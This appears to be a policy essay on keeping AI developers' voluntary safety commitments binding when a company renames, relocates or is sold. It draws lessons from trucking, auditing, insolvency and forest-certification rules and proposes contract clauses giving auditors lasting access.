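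In the White House accord and the US testing agreements, developers made promises only to the US government. If one of those developers moved its company, staff and computers to Britain, the British government could ask for new promises but couldn't insist on the old ones. The US government could complain, or use government contracts and chip export licences to put pressure on the developer. But since federal law doesn't require testing, the developer could abandon its promises after moving and still keep its American customers, subject to state laws such as California's SB 53.

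## How other inspected industries deal with firms that return under a new identity

Trucking companies, auditors, indebted businesses and timber producers have also had reasons to drop an old identity and carry on the same work. Regulators and certification bodies have tried to deal with this for decades, and their results offer some evidence of what works. The evidence is best for American trucking, where a government office counted the firms suspected of doing this and compared their crashes with those of other firms.

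### Trucking companies that re-register

A US trucking or bus company that works across state lines needs a registration number from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA). The agency records the company's inspections, crashes and fines under that number. If the agency orders the company to stop operating, the owner can close it, apply for a new number and continue with the same vehicles and drivers. The industry calls these firms chameleon carriers.

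Until 2008, a banned US bus or trucking company could easily return under a new identity. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012), its owner could apply online using the banned company's name, address and phone number, and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) had no process for detecting this. In August 2008, a bus crashed in Sherman, Texas, killing 17 passengers. FMCSA had ordered its operator out of service two months earlier, but the operator had continued under a new identity.

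In 2009, the US Government Accountability Office identified 20 bus companies that were probably banned firms operating under new names. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration had shut down one of the banned firms, a California operator, over an unpaid fine of about $5,000. Its apparent successor worked out of a shop with the old company's brochures and business cards on the counter.

For the 2012 report, GAO searched for such firms in bulk. It compared each new applicant's registration details, such as its name, address, phone number and officers, with those of every carrier registered since 1974. GAO classified an applicant as having "chameleon attributes" if it closely matched an older carrier that had a motive to disappear, such as a severe crash, a fine or an order to stop operating. One applicant matched an older carrier on six details, but GAO didn't flag it because the older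 carrier had no such history.

| Year | New applicants | With chameleon attributes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 49,232 | 759 | 1.5% |
| 2006 | 50,170 | 877 | 1.7% |
| 2007 | 54,581 | 895 | 1.6% |
| 2008 | 51,219 | 965 | 1.9% |
| 2009 | 55,404 | 1,008 | 1.8% |
| 2010 | 65,631 | 1,136 | 1.7% |

The number of flagged firms rose by half in five years, but mostly because more companies applied. Their share of applicants barely moved.

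FMCSA objected that a match can be innocent, since unrelated companies choose similar names and owners reincorporate after a divorce or a death. GAO tested this and found that older carriers with a motive to change identity matched new applicants about twice as often as older carriers without one. This is decent evidence that the method detects more than coincidence, though a bad crash can also lead an owner to sell the business for legitimate reasons. GAO said that only an investigation could show whether a flagged firm was a chameleon.

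Of the 5,640 flagged carriers, 18% were later involved in a crash that killed or injured someone, compared with 6% of the other 320,597 applicants. Crashes involving flagged carriers killed 217 people and injured 3,561 between 2005 and 2010.

Some of that gap may exist because flagged carriers drove more miles rather than less safely. GAO compared carriers without adjusting for miles driven, and its figures included applicants that never operated. Many real newcomers leave the industry soon after applying, whereas a firm continuing an old business can have its trucks on the road from the first day. Flagged carriers were less likely than other applicants to be ordered out of service (7% against 11%), so their higher crash rate wasn't leading FMCSA to shut more of them down.

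### What FMCSA did about it

After the Sherman crash, FMCSA began vetting every application from bus companies that carry passengers for hire, and in 2009 it added household movers. A computer compared each application with the records of poorly performing carriers, and a small team then investigated. By May 2011 the team had rejected 1,408 of 5,777 applications, sometimes simply because the applicant didn't answer its questions. Another 594 applicants withdrew.

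Another 527 movers changed their applications to freight, which FMCSA wasn't vetting. Officials suspected that some did so to avoid vetting but couldn't be certain. Freight companies made up 94% of the carriers GAO flagged, so FMCSA's vetting covered only a small part of the problem and was easy to avoid.

GAO still thought vetting was the most effective point to act, because an applicant must satisfy FMCSA before it gets permission to operate, whereas afterwards the agency must gather evidence and prove that the company is a chameleon. Doing so was slow and expensive, partly because a 2010 decision had left it unclear whether FMCSA should use a federal test or each state's rules on successors. The fine for evading regulation was also trivial, at $200 to $500 for a first violation.

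FMCSA's *Amendment to Agency Rules of Practice* (2012) created a federal procedure, now section 386.73 of the trucking regulations, that lets the agency order a "reincarnated" carrier to stop operating. The agency can also merge the new company's records with the old one's, so that past violations count against the new company.

Mondaq's *Chameleon Carriers*, a law-firm article from 2026, lists 13 factors that FMCSA may weigh. They include:

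- whether the owners created the new company to evade requirements
- what the buyer paid for the assets
- when one company closed and the other opened
- whether the two share owners, managers, drivers, vehicles, premises or insurance
- how the new company presents itself to the public

Under a companion regulation, reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, FMCSA considers whether there is "substantial continuity" between the companies. The injured man in the Californian ladder case lost under a stricter continuation test, and the buyer's fair cash payment counted heavily against him. FMCSA treats the price as one factor among many. The regulation also covers affiliates linked by common ownership, management, control or family relationship, so it can reach an owner who registers the new company in a relative's name.

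But continuity alone doesn't break the rule. FMCSA must also find that the companies used the arrangement to avoid something, such as an order, a penalty or a link to a bad safety record. For example, a daughter who inherits her father's trucks and registers a new company doesn't break the rule, even if every driver stays.

### Whether the trucking rule worked

FMCSA did most of what GAO recommended. It adopted GAO's matching method, trained over 850 auditors and others in 2012, and began vetting all new applicants, including freight companies, in February 2016, according to GAO's follow-up.

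The Mondaq article describes use of the prohibition so far as "essentially nonexistent", but predicts that this will change. The maximum fine for defying an order is now $29,980 a day, but that isn't much of a deterrent if the agency hardly ever issues one. A carrier can also usually suspend the order during a review by petitioning in time.

Recent reporting suggests that the practice continues. FreightWaves' *Inside hotshot trucking's ghost fleets* examined 32 carriers that together reported 38 trucks to the government, although roadside inspectors had recorded 6,082 different vehicles under their numbers. Inspectors had stopped one Ford pickup 15 times under seven carriers' numbers. The article describes how an owner facing scrutiny can let one number lapse and apply for another, which comes with a clean record and a new 18-month probation period. But its figures don't show how many of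 the 32 were replacing banned companies. Some carriers may have had a different motive that the article also describes, which is that reporting only one truck lowers the cost of insurance.

Drivers can even change identity during a journey. FreightWaves' *FMCSA Renews CMV Marking Rules as Industry Grapples With Violations and Fraud* describes folders of magnetic signs, each with a different registration number, which drivers swap on the cab door. It also quotes a leaked government memo from November 2025 that called patterns such as shared addresses and rapid turnover of registration numbers "systemic weaknesses".

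FMCSA launched a new registration system in May 2026 that checks applicants' identity documents and scans their faces. The Blaze's *Fraudulent trucking carriers just ran out of road with new registration system* (2026) reports the Department of Transportation's estimate that several thousand suspicious registration numbers are tied to fraudulent carriers. The department was promoting its new system at the time, and the estimate isn't comparable with GAO's yearly counts. Face scans should make it harder for a banned owner to reapply personally, but they won't help much if a relative applies instead.

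Congress evidently isn't satisfied either. *Catching chameleons* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reported in October on two rival bills. One, the REVOKE Act, would let the transportation secretary immediately deactivate a number whose registration is invalid, according to FleetOwner's *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules*.

GAO's yearly counts end in 2010, before the rule existed, so they can't show whether it reduced the number of chameleon carriers. Most likely, screening stopped some of them before they began operating, but the rule against those already operating did little because FMCSA rarely used it.

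### Auditors that try to leave during an investigation

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects and disciplines the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Congress created it in 2002 after the Enron scandal. A firm must register with the Board before it can audit these companies.

A firm facing discipline might try to give up its registration before the Board decides, or move its partners and clients into a new firm with no record. Nobody seems to have counted such attempts or measured the harm they caused in published work, so this regime is more useful as an example of how to design rules than as evidence of how well they work.

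Under the PCAOB's *Section 2. Registration and Reporting*, a firm that wants to withdraw its registration must ask permission and certify that it no longer does the work that requires registration. While the request is pending, the firm may not prepare audit reports, and the PCAOB publicly discloses that the firm has asked to withdraw.

If the Board does nothing for 60 days, the withdrawal normally takes effect. But the Board can delay it for up to 18 months from the date it received the request, to finish an inspection or investigation. If formal disciplinary proceedings are pending when either period ends, the firm stays registered until the proceedings end, including any appeal, unless the Board decides otherwise.

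Suppose a firm under investigation files its request on 1 March 2026. The Board has until 30 April to order a delay, which could last until 1 September 2027. If the Board opens disciplinary proceedings in August 2027, the firm remains registered until they finish. Throughout this period, the firm answers to the Board and can't earn money from the audits it wanted to give up.

A firm also can't easily escape oversight by lying in its request to leave. If the Board finds within three years reasonable grounds to believe the request was materially inaccurate or incomplete, it reinstates the registration retroactively, as if the firm had never left.

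The PCAOB's *Form 4* covers the second escape route, moving to a new firm. An auditor that changes its legal form or its state or country of incorporation can keep its registration by filing this form within 14 days. A majority of the old firm's owners must also make up a majority of the new firm's owners. If six of ten partners continue, the firm qualifies with four new partners but not with seven, because the six would then be a minority.

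Another route covers mergers and acquisitions. Most of the old firm's owners must become owners or employees of the new one, and the old firm must stop practising as a public accounting firm. If the business that joins it has a troubled history, such as having issued audits without registering, the new firm gets only a temporary registration, normally for at most 91 days, while the Board considers a full application.

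In every case, the successor must agree to cooperate with the Board's requests for documents and testimony, and must require its staff to agree to the same as a condition of their jobs. It must also take responsibility for what the old firm did, so that the Board can discipline the successor for it. If the old firm failed to report something, the successor has to report it.

A firm can refuse these conditions, but then the Board won't let it keep the old registration. Goelzer (2008), then a Board member, explained the reasoning in *Statement on Consideration of Adopting Rules on Reporting*. A firm that is really the old one "in different clothing" shouldn't have to start again, but a firm that deserves scrutiny shouldn't be able to avoid the application process. He noted that the form is optional because any new firm can apply from scratch.

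A firm with a poor record can therefore either keep practising without a break and accept its history, or apply as a newcomer and wait for the Board, which may ask questions and refuse. Either way, the Board does not have to prove that the firm reorganised to evade oversight.

One limit of the design is that some firms stop responding. Since 2025, the Board has been able to treat two consecutive years without reports or fees as a request to withdraw. It must warn the firm first and isn't required to remove it, so a firm can't be sure that silence will end its registration.

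### Indebted companies that rise again

In insolvency, the obligation being shed is usually a debt. The directors of a failing company transfer its business to a new one for little or nothing, leave the debts with the old company and put it into liquidation. Lawyers call the new company a phoenix. Buying a business out of insolvency is legal and can save jobs, so Britain and Australia have had to distinguish honest rescues from abuse.

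Britain's main rule, section 216 of the Insolvency Act 1986, restricts reuse of a failed company's name. Anyone who was a director in the year before a company went into insolvent liquidation may not help run another business under the same name, or one similar enough to suggest a connection, for five years. Breaking the rule is a crime, and section 217 makes the director personally liable for the new company's debts.

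A director can still take part if a court gives permission, or if the new company buys the business from the liquidator or administrator and notifies creditors properly. A sister company that was already trading under the name for the whole year before the liquidation can also keep it.

The rule doesn't depend on motive. In *Ad Valorem Factors v Ricketts* (2003), a director had moved from Air Component Company to Air Equipment Company. The Court of Appeal held him personally liable because the names were too similar, although nobody had shown that he was running a phoenix scheme.

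Section 216 restricts firms that keep their name, because Parliament was concerned that customers and suppliers would go on trusting a familiar business after it had shed its debts. An AI developer that moves its work to a new company but keeps its famous brand would benefit from the same kind of trust. The section does not apply to a British director who chooses a completely new name, even if he keeps the staff, the premises and the customers.

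Britain's measures against phoenix companies appear to work poorly. In 2024 the National Audit Office, which audits the government's spending, reported a tax authority estimate that these companies had cost about £500 million in unpaid tax in 2022–23, around 15% of the tax debt the authority lost. Only seven of the more than 6,000 directors disqualified in the preceding few years were disqualified for phoenixing. Disqualification is separate from the penalties in sections 216 and 217, so the figure doesn't directly measure the use of those sections, but it suggests that officials rarely pursue phoenixing as such.

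Australia instead targeted the transfer of assets, through the Treasury Laws Amendment (Combating Illegal Phoenixing) Act 2020. The Act covers "creditor-defeating dispositions", which are broadly sales for less than the market value, or less than the best price reasonably available, that keep property out of creditors' reach. Liquidators can ask a court to undo such a sale if the company was insolvent at the time, became insolvent because of the sale, or failed within the following year. The Act also created offences for directors and for advisers who arrange these deals, and stopped directors from backdating their resignations by more than 28 days.

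The consultancy PwC had estimated the cost for three Australian government agencies in 2018. It put the direct impact of potential illegal phoenix activity at between A$2.85 billion and A$5.13 billion in 2015–16:

| Who lost | Low estimate, A$ million | High estimate, A$ million |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses owed money | 1,162 | 3,171 |
| Employees | 31 | 298 |
| Government | 1,660 | 1,660 |

The range is wide because it is hard to tell a deliberate business failure from an ordinary one, and PwC's title describes the activity only as "potential". The estimate predates the Act, so it shows why Australia legislated but not whether the law worked.

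In *Intellicomms v Tecnologie Fluenti* (2022), an early case under the Act, the Supreme Court of Victoria set aside a sale of assets that a company had made on the day it went into liquidation. The buyer had been formed only weeks earlier and was run by the sister of the seller's director. Because the facts were so obvious, we can't tell from this case how the Act would apply to a better-disguised transfer. A sale to the same sister at a fair price would probably have been lawful.

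### Timber and palm-oil companies that leave or hide affiliates

Forest certification is the closest of the four to a voluntary AI commitment. No law requires a company to join the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) or the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), but members can use a label that some buyers insist on.

A member of a certification scheme can escape an adverse finding by resigning. In 2018, the complaints panel of the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) found that Lonsum, an Indonesian palm-oil company in the Indofood group, had broken labour standards. Lonsum disputed the decision and withdrew in January 2019, saying it would rely on Indonesia's own certification scheme. It lost the RSPO label and buyers could see that it had left, but RSPO could no longer supervise how it treated its workers.

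A hidden affiliate is harder to deal with, because a group can keep its certified business compliant while clearing forest through a company it doesn't admit to owning. FSC therefore applies its rules on illegal logging, forest clearance and human rights to the whole corporate group, including parts that have never sought a certificate.

FSC used to define the group mainly by majority ownership, with a threshold of 51%. Since 2023 its policy has defined it by control, meaning the power to direct another company's performance through ownership, contract or other means. The Accountability Framework, a set of definitions that environmental organizations developed for supply chains, takes a similar approach, and its signs of control include common family ownership, shared management, financial control and shared addresses. A company that held 40% of another's shares and supplied all its senior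 managers could easily have stayed outside the group under the older test, but would have trouble doing so under the newer one.

The Korindo case shows why the whole corporate group matters. Korindo, an Indonesian-Korean conglomerate, held FSC certificates for its wood products. After the campaign group Mighty Earth complained in 2017, an FSC panel found that Korindo's palm-oil business had cleared natural forest in Indonesia. Korindo replied that it had acted legally, with government permits. FSC at first continued the relationship on condition that Korindo made improvements, but ended it in 2021 when the two sides couldn't agree on how to verify them. Korindo said it was surprised by the decision and had made progress.

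Korindo didn't dispute that it owned the plantations, but ownership was in question in the case of Asia Pulp & Paper (APP), an Indonesian company that FSC cut ties with in 2007 over forest destruction. Jackson Wijaya, whose father ran APP, owned Paper Excellence, which went on to buy Canadian paper mills that held FSC certificates. In 2023 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published evidence of close working links between the companies, and campaigners alleged that they were one group. Paper Excellence replied that it was independent of APP and that Wijaya was its sole owner.

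In early 2025, after learning that Wijaya was taking control of APP itself, FSC suspended the process for APP's possible return while it reviewed the corporate relationship. The change of control doesn't prove that the earlier denial was false, but it shows that a certification body may have to do a lot of work to establish who controls whom, even when the companies are large and the press has covered them for years.

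There are no official statistics on how many hidden affiliates exist or how much forest they clear. FSC's rule has clearly led to consequences for groups whose ownership is known, but it is much less certain how well the rule works against groups that conceal their ownership.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

The regimes differ most in what an authority can refuse or undo, and Britain and Australia differ from each other on this too:

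| Regime | What the authority can refuse or undo | Must it show an intention to evade? | Evidence of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| US trucking | Registration and permission to operate | Not to question an applicant; yes to shut down a reincarnated carrier | Many rejected applications, little later enforcement |
| US auditors | Withdrawal, and a successor's registration | No | Strong design, no count of attempts |
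| British insolvency | Reuse of the name; directors' protection from personal liability | No | Large tax losses and few disqualifications |
| Australian insolvency | The transfer of assets | Not to undo a sale | A clear early win in court; cost estimate predates the law |
| Forest certification | Certificate and label | No | Works on known groups, slow on disputed ones |

Firms that return under a new identity should be easier to detect in AI. FMCSA had about 66,000 new applicants in 2010, most of them tiny, while perhaps a dozen companies train frontier models. Noticing that one of them had moved its researchers and data centres into a new company would not require GAO's matching software.

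But GAO's matching was easier than proving that a suspected chameleon was the old company and was trying to escape something. Having only a few developers to check doesn't make the proof easier. AI developers also have better lawyers than small trucking firms, and more plausible commercial reasons for reorganising. xAI's merger into a SpaceX subsidiary would score highly on the trucking rule's continuity factors, since the business, models and owner carried over. It still wouldn't count as a reincarnation, because nothing shows that the companies merged to avoid a safety commitment.

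The auditors' rules avoid this problem by making the successor accept the old firm's history in exchange for something it needs. Voluntary AI pledges usually come with no comparable benefit. A developer doesn't need anyone's permission to train a model in the United States, so it can decline the old promises and keep working. The White House could refuse to call the new company a signatory, but the company would lose only the public credit. Even the EU's AI Act, which lets regulators remove a model from the European market, doesn't require developers to get a licence before training.

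FSC manages without a legal licence because enough buyers want its label. An AI safety certificate could work the same way if large customers, insurers or governments refused to deal with developers that lacked one, but at present they mostly don't ask for one. Lonsum's resignation also shows that a company can leave a scheme when it decides the label is worth less to it than freedom from inspection.

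The trucking evidence also depends on there having been thousands of crashes, which let GAO compare crash rates. If the main danger from a relabelled AI developer is a rare catastrophe, there will be too few cases to show that such developers are three times as dangerous as the rest. A regulator would have to justify its rules by pointing to missing safeguards or lost information, which developers could more easily dismiss as paperwork.

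The 527 movers who became freight applicants didn't have to hide or set up a new company, because they could pick a category on the form that nobody was checking. The AI Act's exclusion for research before a model reaches the market could give AI developers a similar way to avoid checks.

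## Contract terms that would make a commitment follow the work

US regulators can keep a trucking company off the road, but they have no similar power to stop a developer from training a model. A developer can give another party similar but weaker leverage by signing a contract.

A contract needs an identified counterparty, duties definite enough for a judge to tell whether the developer has performed them, and a remedy if it hasn't. American courts also generally expect each side to give something in return, and a developer that posts a promise on its website gets nothing specific back. The White House accord is a little closer to a contract because Trump signed it alongside the executives. But it gives nobody a remedy if a company ignores it, and House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as "a statement of principles" made up of voluntary commitments, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe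 into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

### Who could hold the contract

An auditor is the obvious counterparty, but several others have more leverage.

| Counterparty | What it could demand | Why it might not enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Access to models, staff and records, and the right to publish | The developer pays it, and a breach costs it little more than its fee |
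| Government agency | Testing before release, as a condition of buying the product | Officials may need the product, and a new administration may lose interest |
| Large customer | Proof of a current audit before it renews | It has built its own business on the model |
| Investor | Approval rights over restructuring | It may profit if the developer drops a costly promise |
| Insurer | A yearly audit as a condition of cover | It competes for clients, and its losses stop at the policy limit |
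| Compute supplier | Compliance as a condition of using its data centres | It would lose a huge customer, and may own part of it |

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators by their overall governance, not just by whether they meet the regulatory minimum. But US law caps nuclear operators' liability at the amount of insurance available, so insurers have little financial reason to worry about damage above the cap.

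A compute supplier could stop a training run, which no auditor can do. But suppliers are often also partners. In a 2024 inquiry, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). A supplier with a stake in its customer's success would lose sales and damage that stake by cutting the customer off.

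Suppliers do use such rights when it suits them. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company behind Cursor, a coding tool, in August 2026 (Shah and Kalia, 2026). Cursor ran partly on OpenAI's models, under a contract that gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control. OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would cancel, and proposed a shutoff date of 12 November. It argued that Musk's companies had broken contracts before. OpenAI also competes with SpaceX's AI business, so the case shows that a change-of-control clause works when the supplier wants to use it, but a friendlier supplier might have let the cancellation period expire.

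The best arrangement is probably for the auditor to hold the rights of access, because it knows what to look for, and for customers and compute suppliers to make their own contracts conditional on a current audit. A developer that got rid of its auditor would then give several richer companies a reason to renegotiate.

### What the terms would have to do

The EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework is a working model of a voluntary promise with proper terms for leaving. The EDPB (2026), the board of European data protection regulators, explains that an American company can receive personal data from Europe without extra safeguards if it certifies that it will follow the framework's privacy principles. Joining is voluntary, but once a company has joined, "effective compliance is compulsory" under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework Principles*.

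Lawyers drafting a similar promise for AI would probably start with the phrase "successors and assigns". In a merger, this mostly repeats what the law does anyway. In an asset sale, even a contract with this phrase can't impose duties on a buyer that hasn't signed it, so the parties can only restrict the seller, by forbidding it to sell the models until the buyer signs too.

The bankruptcy of 23andMe, a DNA-testing company, shows how this can work. The company's privacy statement promised customers that it would still apply to their data after a sale to a "new entity". In March 2025 the FTC's chairman quoted that promise to the officials overseeing the bankruptcy and argued that any buyer should expressly agree to it (Ferguson, 2025). A nonprofit that 23andMe's co-founder had set up that May won the bidding at $305 million, according to OPB's *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe to a nonprofit led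 by its founder* (2025). It agreed to honour the existing policies on deletion and research "in perpetuity", as White and Williams' *Bankruptcy Court Issues Order Approving 23andMe Sale* notes. Bloomberg Government's *23andMe's Genetic Data Sale Shifts Privacy Scrutiny to Buyer* reported that it also agreed to obey laws that might not have applied to it as a nonprofit.

The Missouri Attorney General describes another condition that requires any later buyer of the genetic data to adopt the nonprofit's privacy commitments in full. Without this term, a promise might bind the first buyer but not the next. But the nonprofit agreed to these terms while it needed a court's approval and faced objections from many states. A solvent AI developer wouldn't need a court hearing to sell its models, so the pressure to keep its commitments in place would have to come from its contract.

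The contract has to cover every company in the group that trains or deploys the models. The order in *Federal Trade Commission v. Ascend* covers affiliates by defining the corporate defendants to include their "subsidiaries, affiliates, successors, and assigns". A contract can't do this as easily, because if only a subsidiary signs an audit contract, its parent hasn't promised anything. The auditor should therefore insist that the group's top company sign.

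The duties should also attach to named models and their weights, so that they don't depend only on who the developer is. A company that leaves the Data Privacy Framework must keep protecting the data it received as a member for as long as it holds that data, or return or delete it. The equivalent for AI would be a list of models that stay open to inspection, along with any models built from them, no matter who holds them or where. People would argue over which models count as built from a listed one, because a laboratory can train a new model on an old one's answers without copying any weights, and almost every developer reuses some code from its last model.

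For a change of control, the Framework requires a company that is about to disappear in a merger to notify the Commerce Department in advance. The company should also indicate what the new entity will do:

- continue under a certification it already has
- certify for the first time
- adopt another safeguard, such as a written agreement

If the company will do none of these, it must promptly return or delete the data. This would help with relabelling because a buyer couldn't keep the old safety page online without saying whether it accepted the promise. Letting an auditor veto the sale would be stronger than requiring notice, but few investors would agree to it. Even California settled for 21 days' notice of the main changes at OpenAI.

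A developer that simply wants to leave should also have to give enough notice for the auditor to finish inspecting any model in training. The auditor should keep its access to models and records from the contract period after the developer leaves. Otherwise, the developer could leave just before an embarrassing report. The departure and the reason for it should be public. The Commerce Department keeps a public record of companies it has removed from the Framework. According to PrivacyTrust, the record includes the reason for each removal. Companies that leave must also delete any statement implying that they still take part.

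The contract also needs a condition for re-entry. Otherwise a developer could leave before a risky training run and rejoin after it, much as an audit firm might try to drop its registration during an investigation. The condition could be an inspection of everything the developer trained while it was out.

The hardest term to draft is the payment for a breach. If a developer shuts its auditor out, the auditor's own loss is small, so ordinary damages would be small. The parties can fix a sum in advance, but American courts enforce it only if it is a reasonable forecast of the loss and not a penalty. Here, the loss falls mostly on the public, and nobody can price it. If the developer deposited a bond with an outside agent at the start, the auditor would at least not have to collect from a company that had moved its money, but a court might still call the bond a penalty.

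### A specimen clause

A short version of these terms might read:

1. The Group is the Developer, its successors and assigns, and every company that controls it, that it controls, or that shares a controller with it.
2. The Covered Models are the models in Schedule A, any model that the Group trains with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and any model that anyone builds from the weights of a Covered Model.
3. The Developer shall give the Auditor the access in Schedule B to the Covered Models and all records about them, and shall ensure that every company in the Group does the same.
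4. No company in the Group may sell a Covered Model, or give its weights to anyone outside the Group, until the recipient has signed this agreement.
5. The Developer shall publish 60 days' notice of any change in its name, country or control, and of any transfer under clause 4.
6. The Developer may end this agreement after 180 days' public notice with reasons. Clauses 3 and 4 continue for three years for models trained before the end date. To rejoin, the Developer shall let the Auditor inspect every model trained in the interval.
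7. The Developer shall deposit a bond with an escrow agent. If an arbitrator finds a breach, the agent shall pay the bond to a named charity, and the arbitrator may also order access.

A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download couldn't sign this without an exception to clause 4.

A change of name is easy to deal with because the developer is still the same legal person and owes the same access. Under clause 5, the public learns which company is now bound by the promise.

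After a merger like xAI's, the surviving company takes on the old company's obligations. The new parent falls within the definition of the Group but hasn't signed the contract. If the parent moved training to a different subsidiary, the developer would be in breach of clause 3 with no power to fix it, and the auditor could claim the bond but might not be able to enter the building. A stricter version would make the takeover itself a breach unless the parent signed before closing.

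Clause 4 may fail in an asset sale. If the auditor hears about the sale in time, it can ask a court to stop the transfer until the buyer signs. If the developer sells secretly, a buyer that knew about the contract may be liable for helping to break it, but one that didn't know probably takes the models without being bound by it. The auditor's position is worse in bankruptcy, because American law lets a bankrupt company reject many of its continuing contracts, leaving the other side with a claim for money, and a court can often approve a sale free of earlier claims on the assets. The auditor would then have to hope for a public fight like the one over 23andMe.

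The clause is weakest against a licence-and-hire deal. If Microsoft received model weights in a deal like Inflection's, it would have had to sign the commitment first, even though its licence was non-exclusive. But Microsoft could have hired the staff and declined the weights. The clause wouldn't then cover the new team's models, because a company outside the Group would have trained them from scratch. The contract can't stop people from resigning, and California, where many of them work, bans most agreements not to join a competitor. The drafters could add a duty to announce the departure of, say, a third of the research staff. The public would then know that the commitment had lost its substance, but the new employer still wouldn't be bound by it.

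Moving abroad doesn't end a contract. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention, under which their courts generally enforce foreign arbitration awards, so an auditor could find it easier to collect an award overseas than a regulator would to collect a fine. Access to the developer's sites and staff may be harder to enforce, because the new country could forbid foreign inspectors to enter a data centre or question staff, and its courts can refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with public policy. If the developer set up an unrelated company abroad with new money and new weights, the clause wouldn't bind that company.

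### Deception and negligence

Some promises have legal consequences even without a signed contract. Section 5 of the FTC Act, the basis for the agency's warning to Facebook and WhatsApp, prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, including false claims to consumers. The FTC said that using customers' data in a way materially inconsistent with the promises they received could be unfair without their express consent, even if the company was open about it. The ban on unfair practices matters because an acquiring company might avoid a ban on deception alone by announcing a new policy.

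A promise to test future models doesn't involve customers' data, so this reasoning may not help enforce it. A business that bought an AI product because of the seller's safety framework might have a better argument.

The FTC may soon have to take a position. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating AI companies, though Keith notes that at that point it hadn't said whether it had found any violation. It later sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, these asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards and for some marketing materials, which suggests that the agency could compare what the companies did with what they told customers. Eight state attorneys general have also sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws.

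Negligence, by contrast, depends on how carefully a company behaved. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force" through negligence law. They rely partly on a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs didn't carry one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo at risk. By the same reasoning, an AI developer couldn't defend a missing safeguard just by showing that its rivals had dropped it too.

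If this argument works, it is unusually effective against relabelling, because a new company has to take reasonable care in its own work, so nobody needs to prove that it inherited a promise. The old company's safety framework could also be evidence that the engineers knew about a precaution and thought it practical.

"Legal force" seems too strong. A court may treat a published standard as evidence of reasonable care, but it doesn't have to adopt the standard, and the tugboat's owners hadn't promised to carry a radio. Someone also has to suffer harm and show that the missing precaution caused it. Suing after the harm is a poor way to enforce a promise meant to prevent a catastrophe, especially if the damage would exceed everything the developer owns. It also doesn't help an auditor that loses access to a model before the model has hurt anyone.

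### The Everalbum order

The FTC usually settles deception cases through consent orders, which turn broken promises into legal duties. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company told users it would apply face recognition only if they switched it on, but had switched it on automatically for most of them. It also alleged that the company kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Everalbum settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the order became final in May 2021.

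The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* defines the respondent as "Everalbum, Inc., also doing business as Ever and Paravision, and its successors and assigns", which covers the name Everalbum was already using to sell face recognition. On 7 September 2021 the company changed its legal name to Paravision, Inc. It mentioned the change in a footnote to its compliance report, where it went through the order part by part and accepted that it had to comply with all of it.

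The rename therefore did not free the company from the order, and no source suggests that the company intended it to. But this was an easy test, because the company remained the same legal person and the order would have bound it even under a brand that the FTC did not know about.

Other parts of the order would matter more in a harder case. Everalbum had to delete any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" from users' biometric data, so the duty applied to the technology as well as to the company's conduct. Commissioner Chopra praised the order for making Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception". For ten years, the company must also give a copy of the order to any business that results from a change in its structure and get a signed acknowledgment, so a successor would find it hard to claim it didn't know about the order. The order lasts at least 20 years.

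The order also has gaps. Its definition of the respondent doesn't mention subsidiaries or affiliates, and Paravision's report lists a Canadian subsidiary that does research and development for it. The order does cover agents, and anyone who knows of it and acts "in active concert or participation" with the company, which probably includes a subsidiary doing its parent's research. The wording in the Ascend order would have settled the point. The company must give notice of a merger or sale within 14 days of the change, so the FTC might learn of a sale only after it had closed. The phrase "successors and assigns" also doesn't automatically bind every buyer. In *Regal Knitwear v. NLRB* (1945), the US Supreme Court treated the effect of those words in a labour order as depending on the buyer's actual relationship with the original company.

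The FTC also had to allege deception before it could obtain any of this. Everalbum paid nothing and would owe civil penalties only if it violated the order, as JD Supra notes. An AI developer could break one promise with little penalty before an order bound it to keep the next.

### Will anyone sign, and will anyone sue?

Strict terms may put developers off signing. Suppose again that public credit for a promise is worth 10 to a developer and compliance costs 14. Signing and complying leaves the developer at −4, compared with 0 for not signing, so it will sign only if it expects to shed the promise later. A clause that makes the duty follow the work will therefore stop it from signing, but its signature would have been worth little to anyone relying on it. For the developer to sign and intend to comply, customers or governments would have to make the credit worth more than 14, for example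 by refusing to buy from developers without a current audit. Companies accept duties that outlast their membership of the Data Privacy Framework because membership lets them receive data from Europe.

Some of the terms are also much easier than others for an honest developer to accept. It takes almost no effort to name the legal entity making the promise, keep records or announce a departure. A large bond ties up money, and a veto over takeovers frightens investors. An auditor with little bargaining power could give up the veto and the bond and still make it much harder for a developer to escape its commitment silently.

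The other worry is that an auditor paid by the developer won't sue it. It probably won't, since an auditor that sues one client may not get another, and one of Anthropic's embedded evaluators already has a joint business with the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement for auditors, so developers can't shop around for a lenient one. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when staff move between auditor and developer. They call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

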